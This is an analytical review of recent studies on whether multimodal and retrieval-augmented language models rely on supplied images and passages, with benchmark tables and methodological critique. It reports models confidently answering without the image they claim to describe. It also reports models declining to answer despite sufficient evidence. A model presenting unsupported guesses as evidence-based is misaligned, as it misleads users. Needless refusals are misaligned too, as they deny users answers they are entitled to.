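The effect has persisted in newer models, but its size depends greatly on the questions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and gel images. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. Han and colleagues had already removed or rewritten questions that seemed answerable from the text alone. Only 9.2% of the responses given without the images mentioned that anything was missing, although the prompt did ask for an answer.

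In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten sets, several of which Asadi and colleagues had also used. The table gives average accuracy on seven of the ten sets.

| Question set | Main format | No image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | Open-ended | 12% | 89% |
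| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Open-ended | 9% | 84% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | Open-ended | 34% | 88% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | Yes/no and open-ended | 31% | 67% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Multiple choice | 61% | 74% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 57% | 60% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Multiple choice | 41% | 43% |

Models can hardly answer questions about a document image without seeing it, while the images in MedXpertQA-MM raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The same models answered all seven question sets, so whether they score well without images depends largely on the questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) supports this with a benchmark whose questions were drawn from the images. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 percentage points, even on the easiest version of the questions.

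Ahmed and colleagues also checked the B-Clean rule against chance. Without an image, at least one of their five models was correct on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but at least one of five random guessers would have been correct on 69.9%. The figure for open-ended questions, 17.5%, is more informative because those questions have no short list of possible answers. GPT-5.5 complicates the comparison because 79% of its responses without an image were empty. These do not seem to reflect caution, since 38% of its responses with the image were empty too. The gains for GPT-5.5 therefore rest on only 805 questions.

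Swapping in another image tests whether a model detects that the evidence doesn't fit the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, paired each question with the right image, a black one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image from another field. Their 14 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They report mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% of all trials, but a quarter of those trials used the right image, so the maximum is 75%. When the image was black or wrong, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues used a more lenient measure, which doesn't penalize a response that correctly describes the wrong image, and still found rates of 45% to 88% across ten open-weight models.

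### Taking away one passage at a time

With text, a tester can change one passage and leave the rest. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) retrieved five passages for each question with BM25 and chose one as the target, preferably one that the model had listed as used and that the annotations in HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA marked as supporting the answer. They then reran the question with the target removed, replaced by a related passage that did not support the answer, or included twice. The table shows the share of correct answers.

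| Target passage | HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen-3 8B | HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 58.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

The first column covers 200 questions and the others cover 100 each. Deleting the one passage judged most likely to matter halved Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA, and replacing it lowered accuracy about as much. These figures don't show how much an average passage affects accuracy.

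Duplicating the passage left Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged, but Jain and Vedam argue that it still changed the model's behaviour. Their measure combines changes in the answer, the model's stated confidence and the passages it said it used. It averaged 0.074 after duplication, compared with about 0.63 after removal or replacement. But the measure can't fall below zero, so ordinary variation between runs would also produce a positive average. Repeating the original prompt would show how much of the 0.074 comes from the duplicate.

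The more important finding is that supporting passages can substitute for each other. In 51 HotpotQA questions, the search had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one lowered F1 by 0.205 on average, removing the other by 0.186, and removing both by 0.493. In seven of these questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but the model failed when both were removed. One of the seven asked for the name of a book series, *Animorphs*, and the collection had an article on the series and another on one of its books, either of which was enough for the right answer. A test that removes one passage at a time would have labelled both unnecessary, although the model needed at least one of them.

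This effect is smaller than it appears from the averages. Jain and Vedam also compared the loss from removing both passages with the larger of the two single losses on the same question, and the average difference was just 0.046. So on most questions, removing one passage caused nearly as much loss as removing both, though which passage it was varied between questions. With only 51 questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the seven cases are enough to show that it occurs.

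Jain and Vedam also ran the HotpotQA questions with no passages, and Qwen answered 22% correctly. The prompt for this run invited the model to answer from its own knowledge, while the other prompts told it to use only the supplied context. One question was about the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. Qwen answered correctly with the county's article and replied "Unknown" without it. Qwen may not have learned the figure in training, or it may have followed the instruction to use only the supplied context.

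### When irrelevant passages stop a model answering

That instruction can matter a great deal. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) studied what happens when someone tampers with the passages after retrieval, and included two relevant control conditions. The system used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved three passages per question. Its prompt told the model to answer only from the context, or else to reply "Not enough information". Each condition had 147 runs.

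| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages (closed-book) | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model did better with no passages than with the ones the search returned. With irrelevant passages it declined to answer every time, even on questions it could answer from memory. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team with no passages, but declined when the search missed the relevant passage.

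Swapping in irrelevant passages cut accuracy from 77.6% to zero, which would suggest that the model depended entirely on its evidence, but deleting the passages raised accuracy, which would suggest that it needed none. The results probably conflict because the two controls used different instructions. As Fasolino notes, the closed-book prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge, because an instruction to use only the context makes no sense when there is no context. A fairer comparison would use the same instruction in all three conditions, such as permission to use either the passages or memory.

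Fasolino infers that context replaces the model's own knowledge instead of competing with it. The results with irrelevant passages show only that the model followed an instruction to decline when the context didn't help. When a passage is relevant, the model's own knowledge may still help it interpret the passage or choose between candidates. The study is also small, with one model and 37 different questions about well-known subjects, some of which came up more than once.

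### Unneeded evidence may still be used

As with the Joker question, a right answer without the evidence doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence when it was there. In the *Animorphs* case, the model could answer correctly with either article removed, but it must have used at least one of them.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report that a model trained on hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy on SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 91% for a model trained on both sentences. Many researchers had taken such results as a sign that the full model also relied on clues in the hypothesis, and the paper tested this inference.

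Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that a simpler model could answer from superficial clues, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. It was false under the original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, and true under the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that did not use the premise would give the same label both times and be wrong on the rewritten example.

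The full model gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change tested on SNLI. For the sixth, from "neither" to "true", it did so in only 42%. So the full model was mostly using the premises, even though it could often have answered correctly without them. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found more mixed results. Some models trained on the full input do rely on one part of it, depending on the task and the data.

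The same caution applies to the mirage scores. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them. Leaving aside variation between runs, adding the images must have changed the answer from wrong to right on at least 28 of every 100 questions. For the other 48 right answers, it is unclear whether the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

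Training gives models little reason to use an image that they don't need. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss only slightly worse than the best model overall when the question nearly determines the answer. The gap between the two losses is

I(A; V | Q),

the amount of information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the gap is close to zero, training barely distinguishes the two models. This shows how a model could come to ignore images without being penalised, but not that any particular model does.

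Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in models' internal activity. They labelled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it had the same answer and similar wording. If the model answered confidently both times but differently, they used the label "ambiguous", because the image might have informed the answer given with it or merely prompted a different mirage. Simple classifiers could often tell mirage-like responses from others by the model's internal activity, and on VQA-RAD the best were right about 97% of the time. But because the labels came from comparing outputs, the classifiers detect cases where the model would have responded in much the same way without the image, which doesn't show that it ignored the image.

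The most informative swap is therefore one that changes the correct answer, as Srikanth and Rudinger's did. If the model's answer changes to match the new evidence, the model has used it. The tester still has to read the new answers, not just count how many correct ones were lost. Fasolino altered names and numbers in the passages, or inserted a "not". With all three passages altered, the model lost 72.0% of the answers it had previously got right. It repeated an altered detail in only 15.2% of those runs. In 62.9% it did not commit to an answer, though it sometimes quoted the false detail.

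## Sorting cases by whether the evidence was sufficient

Instead of removing or altering the evidence, researchers can let the system run as usual, label each question by whether the system obtained enough evidence to answer it, and compare that label with whether the answer was right. This sorts the questions into four groups, with right and wrong answers counted separately for sufficient and insufficient evidence. The comparison should show whether most errors began in the search or later, but it can't show that an answer depended on the evidence. Its reliability also depends on the rule for deciding what counts as enough evidence.

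### A definition that needs no reference answer

Joren and colleagues call the text supplied with a question sufficient context if and only if it supports at least one plausible answer to that question.

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. A′ doesn't have to match the reference answer, so a person or program can label a case without knowing that answer. This makes the idea usable in a running system. In *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a sufficiency check to decide whether to search again.

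The text must also supply the links between its facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it added that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. If the question is ambiguous, the text must answer it under each reading. "What sport does Mia play?" has sufficient context if the text says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball.

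Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example, to label whether the evidence in each case was sufficient. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 80.9% for just checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text. The published precision and recall imply that the evidence was sufficient in 62 cases and insufficient in 53, and that the model mislabelled four of each.

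Those mistakes matter more when one kind of case is rare. If 90% of the texts in a collection were sufficient and the labeller's error rates stayed the same, about 39% of the texts it called insufficient would really be sufficient. Right answers based on those texts would look as if they came from memory or luck.

A model can also label the same text differently from one run to the next. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) gives an example in which the question was how much Metallica earned from touring in 2004. In one run, the model found the figure of $43.1 million for the tour and labeled the text sufficient. In another, it labeled the text insufficient on the grounds that the text gave only the band's total earnings.

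### What models do without enough evidence

The leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of the cases where Joren and colleagues' labeller marked the evidence as insufficient. The researchers think most of these answers came from the models' training, though some questions were yes/no and easy to guess. In other cases, the model combined the text with information from its training. One question asked which role in "Married... with Children" was played by the star of the film *Claudine's Return*. The text listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the role had to come from the model's training. Such an answer can depend on the evidence even when the evidence is insufficient.

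Errors also had several causes when the context was sufficient. Sometimes the text contradicted the reference answer, which the model didn't cause. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In many cases, the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open-weight models questions that each model had already got wrong from memory. Some prompts contained passages with the answer, and others had passages that were probably on topic but didn't include it.

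| Model | Declined, answer not in passages | Declined, answer in passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Three-quarters of these prompts also included the model's earlier wrong answer, which may have made it less likely to decline. Even so, Nemotron almost never declined under conditions where Gemma usually did.

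Some models also decline when they have enough evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports rates of 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), GPT-5 with reasoning declined to answer 32.3% of a set of unambiguous family-relationship puzzles and 74.0% of puzzles that the benchmark counts as having sufficient evidence but that are ambiguous in real families. Many of the refusals on the ambiguous puzzles are arguably right. For example, your brother's mother may not be yours if he is a half-brother.

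Labelling every case as either sufficient or insufficient also hides differences among the insufficient ones. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that say nothing about the answer with pages that give only its broader category. Neither kind is sufficient, but Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time with the first and 55.3% with the second. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, avoids the problem by asking three-part questions and scoring each part separately. But a clear difference between the two models tested disappeared when Mohammadi used another model as the judge.

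### Four cells in an accounting test

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) fills in all four cells with a synthetic accounting benchmark. For each case, the system must identify one of 15 faults, such as a duplicate invoice or a payment missing from the bank, or report that nothing is wrong. The relevant records are spread over 14 tables, including invoices, orders, payments and ledger entries. A program planted the faults, so Ghawate knows which records establish each one. These records form an "evidence contract", which the system never sees.

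Ghawate ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 439 test cases with the same prompt and two different search methods. The first method looked for records whose text resembled the case description. It returned 40 records per case but found only about 1% of the required ones, and the model reported insufficient evidence in 428 cases. The second followed recorded links between transactions, such as the link from an invoice to its payment. It found 77.7% of the required records on average, and this better search raised accuracy from 2.05% to 72.44%.

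With the second method, the results were as follows.

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval sufficient** | 64 | 15 |
| **Retrieval insufficient** | 254 | 95 |

Nine more cases ended in technical failures, bringing the number of cases to 437. The other two test cases are missing because the system could not identify a record to start from. Ghawate still counts these two as failures in the accuracy score, so the accuracy is 318 correct diagnoses out of 439, or 72.44%.

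Ghawate concludes that the search caused most of the errors, since 95 occurred with insufficient retrieval and 15 with sufficient retrieval. But the model was right in 73% of cases with insufficient retrieval and 81% of those with sufficient retrieval, a smaller difference than one would expect if the missing records were essential. Three fault types, which the system never diagnosed correctly, account for 69 of the 95 errors. In the remaining cases, the model was right in 254 of 280 with insufficient retrieval (91%) and 64 of 79 with sufficient retrieval (81%). The two groups may contain different types of case, so this doesn't mean that extra evidence did harm, but it does suggest that the contracts often require more evidence than the model needs to reach the right diagnosis.

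The three fault types indicate more clearly what to repair. For two of them, the search rules prevented the system from following links it needed. The third is a bank transaction with no matching entry in the company's records. No search can return an entry that doesn't exist, so the system needs a separate check for missing entries.

### From 72% to 6%

Ghawate also checked the records that the model returned in support of each diagnosis. The scores fall sharply as the requirement gets stricter.

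| Requirement | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis is right | 318 of 439 | 72.44% |
| Search found every required record | 159 of 437 | 36.38% |
| Search met the strict contract | 80 of 437 | 18.31% |
| Records returned by the model met the strict contract | about 25 of 437 | 5.72% |

The strict contract adds conditions such as the absence of a bank entry. The four-cell table appears to use this contract, because its "sufficient" row contains 79 cases, close to the 80 that met the contract and only half of the 159 that had every required record. About 80 cases in the "insufficient" row therefore had every required record. Even if the diagnosis was right in all of them, at least 174 of the row's 254 right diagnoses were made with a record missing.

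Ghawate reports that 25 cases (5.72%) met the strict contract, and that 311 right diagnoses came with incorrect or incomplete evidence, which leaves seven right diagnoses that passed. If the same check produced both figures, about 18 of the 25 cases had wrong diagnoses. If different checks produced them, the figures aren't comparable. Either way, it would be wrong to read 5.72% as the share of cases with both a right diagnosis and adequate evidence.

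The way the model reports its evidence may account for some of the fall. A case required about six records on average, and the model ran with a low-verbosity setting, which may have kept it from listing them all. Every record it cited was real, but nobody checked whether those records supported its explanations.

### Why a right answer may not need all the evidence

Ghawate offers three possible explanations for the 254 correct diagnoses made with insufficient retrieval: several records may point to the same fault, the contracts may be too strict, or the model may be using shortcuts. To tell these apart, someone would have to remove records until the diagnosis changed. The labelling scheme in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) would not distinguish between them, because it labels a task unsolvable if any necessary evidence is missing and would therefore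 classify all 254 as failures.

Redundant evidence is common outside accounting too. *CORE* (2026) reports that search agents' accuracy on a version of BrowseComp-Plus was much higher than the share of relevant documents they found. The agents probably weren't answering from memory, since the agent in a related test answered only 4.58% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly without searching. They evidently didn't need every document annotators marked as relevant.

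Shortcuts are a particular concern with synthetic data. A conventional classifier, trained on features designed around the same 15 faults, diagnosed 95.44% of Ghawate's test cases correctly without returning any evidence. The classifier is the better tool for someone who needs only the diagnosis, but its accuracy also shows how regular the planted faults are. Real accounts can have several faults at once and inconsistent identifiers, so neither the accuracy scores nor the proportions in the four cells are likely to carry over to them. An auditor may also need all the records in a contract even when the model can guess the fault from fewer.

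### Quadrants that leave out correctness

In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) sort the responses of a medical question-answering system into a similar table. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 59 questions about US preventive-care guidelines. A program checked whether the retrieved passages contained the reference answer, and a model judge scored how closely each response followed the passages.

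| | Response follows the passages | Response does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the passages** | 29 (49.2%), "effective use" | 5 (8.5%), "information blindness" |
| **Answer not in the passages** | 20 (33.9%), "lucky guess" | 5 (8.5%), "correct rejection" |

The columns don't show whether the answers were right. Sivakumar and colleagues describe the lucky guesses as correct answers without evidence, but the left-hand column contains 49 responses and the system got only 42 questions right, so at least seven of those responses must have been wrong. Given 42 right answers and 34 successful searches, the number of right answers without the evidence could be from eight to 25.

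The judge also found 20 responses to be based on passages that supposedly lacked the answer, which is odd. The program that checks the passages may have missed evidence that was worded differently, or the responses may have repeated something in the passages that didn't answer the question. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend a search with better coverage, but if the program missed evidence, it needs fixing instead. "Correct rejection" is also a misleading name, since a model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would fall into the same cell.

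### Evidence lost between the search and the answer

The evidence can also disappear before the search begins or after it succeeds. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separates three kinds of failure:

- retrieval failure, when the search misses the source paragraph
- packing failure, when the answer is not in the text that fits into the prompt
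- generation failure, when the answer is in the prompt but the model's response is wrong

Muthyam tested 500 SQuAD questions on a small, older model, FLAN-T5-base. Before any search, the system split the source paragraphs into chunks and discarded very short chunks. This made 23 questions unanswerable with 80-token chunks, but only three with 140-token chunks. The table shows how the results changed as the system retrieved more chunks, averaged over chunk sizes.

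| Chunks retrieved | Right source found | Answer in prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Going from three chunks to five put the answer in the prompt more often but made the final answers worse. Generation failures rose from at least 26.8% of questions to at least 42.9%. The rates for the three kinds of failure can't be added, because a source the search misses usually counts as a packing failure too.

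Muthyam suggests that the extra text overloaded the model or that the system cut off part of the prompt. The model read at most 512 tokens, and the question came after the passages, so truncation could have removed the question from a long prompt. Muthyam's scheme would still count this as a generation failure, even though the remedy would be to shorten or reorder the prompt rather than improve the model. Exact-match scoring probably also inflates the count of generation failures.

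### Choosing what to repair

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule for finding the cause of a wrong answer. If the retrieved passages lack the information needed to answer the question, the search is at fault. If they contain that information but don't support the answer given, the model is at fault. If they contain the information and support the answer given, someone should check the reference answer and the grader. The rule matched the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated errors. However, the last step can treat a model's mistake as a possible problem with the reference answer or grader. For example, a model may accurately report last year's price from a passage when the question was about this year's.

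Systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different fixes. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search tool. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.6%. Kimi found no document containing the answer in 48.0% of its failures, while DeepSeek found none in over half of its failures.

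Kimi never gave a final answer to 16.5% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for DeepSeek. When Kimi did give a wrong answer, it had failed to find a document containing the answer in only 24.4% of cases. Kimi therefore needs to finish more of its searches and check its answers more carefully, while DeepSeek has more to gain from better search queries.

Liu and Zhu's rule is much looser than Ghawate's, because finding a single document that contains the answer counts as success. The search results showed at most 512 tokens of each document, and the agents typically opened only one to three pages per question. Some errors that Liu and Zhu attribute to poor use of evidence may therefore have occurred because the agent never opened the relevant pages.

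*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern to Ghawate's. Long and colleagues tested 13 systems that answer questions about facts a user mentioned in earlier conversations. In a sample of 300 questions, the evidence was unreachable for 21 and reachable for 279. Of those 279, 220 got a wrong answer and 59 got a right one. They conclude that the main problem is using the evidence, not finding it.

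However, Long and colleagues counted evidence as "within reach" if a separate search tool merely found the right conversation. A system's own search may have missed that conversation, or found it without showing the model the relevant sentence. When the researchers gave the model the evidence directly, it correctly answered 80% to 84% of the previously failed questions. Since the model could usually read the evidence, repairs should probably start with how each system selects and presents it. Under Ghawate's rule, many of these errors might have counted as retrieval failures.

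Testing a fix gives more direct evidence than labelling past failures. Pagadala and colleagues put the right page at the top of two agents' first search results, but the agents often didn't open it. They then put the decisive passage directly into the prompt, which raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. The test used only about 25 questions per agent, so the size of these gains is uncertain. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and gave no answer, even with the passage in its prompt. Better search results alone would not fix those runs, because the agent also needs a rule for when to stop.

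## Wrong answers when the evidence is in the prompt

When researchers put the evidence in the prompt themselves, a wrong answer can't be the fault of the search. But people still describe such failures in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- the passage was present in the prompt
- the model could recite the passage when asked
- the right answer was decodable, meaning that a separate program could read it from the model's internal activity
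- the model used the passage, so that the answer depended on it

Each claim needs its own test. A model may be able to recite a passage perfectly and still not use it to answer.

### Reciting a problem but failing to solve it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems that models usually handle well. They put the information needed for each problem at the start of the prompt, because models usually find information there most easily. They put the question at the end and filled the gap with essays by the investor Paul Graham.

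The problems were of four kinds. In one, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The others came from GSM8K (school mathematics, with worked steps included in the evidence), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

Du and colleagues tested solving and reciting in separate runs. In the recitation run, they prompted the model to copy the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

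| | Solved, no filler | Solved, 30,000 tokens | Recited, no filler | Recited, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

The model recited 970 of 1,000 lengthened MMLU problems, the same share as for the short versions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points. The 30 problems it failed to recite can account for at most three of those points. On the sums, it recited 83% of the long problems and solved 11%, so for at least 72% of them it could copy out the numbers but gave the wrong total. Mistral 7B recited 99% of the long sums and solved 2%.

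The recitation prompt named the sections to copy, so a high score shows that the model could reproduce a labelled block of text on request, but not that it consulted that block when solving the problem. MMLU is also an awkward example of evidence, because the text at the start of the prompt is the exam question itself and the model usually has to answer from its training. The sums are closer to answering from a document, and they show the largest loss.

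### Filler with nothing in it

The essays may have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy still fell by 48 points on the sums, 31.7 on HumanEval, 20.2 on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K. In one example, x1 was 100, x2 equaled x1, and x3 was x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly gave x2 as 100, but then answered that it could not calculate x3 without the value of x2.

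They also masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which were still 30,000 positions apart. Llama lost 50 points on both the sums and HumanEval, and about 20 on each of the other two tasks.

Du and colleagues conclude from these results that input length by itself lowers accuracy. However, the masked test also put the evidence far from the question, which could account for the loss. In another test, they put the spaces first and kept the evidence next to the question. Llama still lost between 7 and 20 points, but it could attend to the spaces. None of the tests removed both the distance and the visible filler, so the separate effect of length remains uncertain.

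Du and colleagues tested the commercial models only with spaces, and the results were mixed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every sum at every length. On the other tasks, 30,000 spaces changed their accuracy by between -7.0 and +6.2 points. The results for Anthropic's Claude are harder to trust. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Its published figures for the sums and for HumanEval are also identical at every length, probably because of a copying error. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation on the commercial models because these models sometimes refused to recite, so the gap between reciting and solving is established only for the two small open models.

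The paper also proposes a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so shortening the prompt can't be the only benefit. On two question sets from RULER, a long-text benchmark, GPT-4o gained between zero and 4.0 points. The method depends on the model copying the right material, because the second prompt leaves out everything else.

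### Small models and passages that contain the answer

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested whether small models can answer from a passage that contains the answer. The 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For 756 of them, Pandey's sample of Wikipedia had a passage containing the reference answer, and Pandey put this passage at the top of the prompt. Pandey also ran each model without passages and separated the questions it already answered correctly from the rest.

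| | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage, wrong without it | 0.0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Still right with the passage | 0.0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Failures labelled "irrelevant" | 100% | 64% | 73% | 61% |
| Failures labelled "refusal" | 0% | 20% | 7% | 24% |

The first row covers questions the model got wrong without passages, and the second covers those it got right, of which SmolLM2 had only 11. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, had no run with guaranteed passages. On 200 questions, it answered 24.0% correctly without passages and 16.5% to 17.5% with ordinary search results.

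Pandey used a program to sort the 2,588 failures from the four smaller models into six categories. SmolLM2 accounts for 756 of these failures because it got every question wrong. Most failures fell into the "irrelevant" category, for answers with no meaningful overlap with the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described Jutland as a body of water between the North Sea and the Baltic. Pandey infers that the model ignored the passage in these cases. That is plausible, but a model can also misinterpret a passage and answer in different words.

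Exact match scored some correct answers as failures. The 3B model, for example, got no credit for a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital. If wordy and partly matching answers count as correct, the 7B model's score in the first row rises from 14.6% to about 21%, so exact match missed nearly a third of the model's correct answers. But the failure rate falls only from about 85% to 79%.

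Exact match may distort the second row more. A model qualified for that row only if, when given no passages, it gave the matching answer with no extra words. If it then began its answer with "According to the context" when given passages, it lost the point even if the answer was still right. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be correct answers given in longer sentences.

The "oracle" passages may also be weaker evidence than their label implies. A passage qualified if it contained the answer's wording, even if it didn't connect the answer to the question. Some of these passages were insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, so refusing to answer was the right response. Pandey found that excluding the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed accuracy by at most one point, but the scoring method may not have identified the unhelpful ones.

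These results are much lower than those of Ross and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.0% of questions correctly from a single page containing the answer. Pandey suggests that models may need more than 7 billion parameters to get above 50%. But going from 7 to 8 billion parameters is unlikely to explain a jump from about 20% to 84%, so much of the difference probably comes from the questions, the passages, the scoring, or the 4-bit compression that Pandey applied to the four smaller models.

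### Where the evidence sits in a long prompt

In 2023, researchers found that models often missed a relevant document in the middle of a long prompt, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle rather than at one end.

The effect is now much smaller in strong models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of 20 documents, with the only document containing the answer placed in each of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Chance alone would produce some gap, and 2.1 points is about ten of the 500 questions. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points. DeepSeek models were more consistent across positions when they reasoned at length before answering.

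The test was fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset and were probably easier to dismiss than the related but unhelpful documents a search engine returns. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, still found the lowest accuracy for information in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks. In ordinary retrieval, though, a good position increases the influence of misleading passages as well as useful ones. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research showing that position matters little in practical RAG for this reason.

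Moving the question has a larger effect than moving the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. When the surrounding text was other problems with worked solutions, three of four recent models did about equally well in both places, even at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four models lost between 16 and 56 points.

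These losses may have little to do with finding evidence, because a model that sees many unanswered problems may answer the wrong one. Among five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within four points of their usual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues accept that confusion with neighbouring questions could explain part of what they call a position effect. They used only 50 problems per condition, so small differences are unreliable.

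### Reading answers from the model's internal activity

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. To find out what information a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict something, such as which document contains the answer.

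In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used probes to identify the relevant document among 30 in a prompt. Wherever that document was, their best probes identified it more often than the models answered correctly, a gap they called "know but don't tell". However, the probe only had to identify the document, while the model had to extract an answer from it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may locate the document and still fail to extract the answer. Their results show that the document's location could be decoded, but they don't show whether the answer could be.

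In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) looked for the correct answer in models' hidden states. The models read a set of facts and rules and judged whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to these three answers and took the most probable as its answer. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 questions on one synthetic test, so it was right only a third of the time. A probe trained on the same model's hidden states was right 83.0% of the time.

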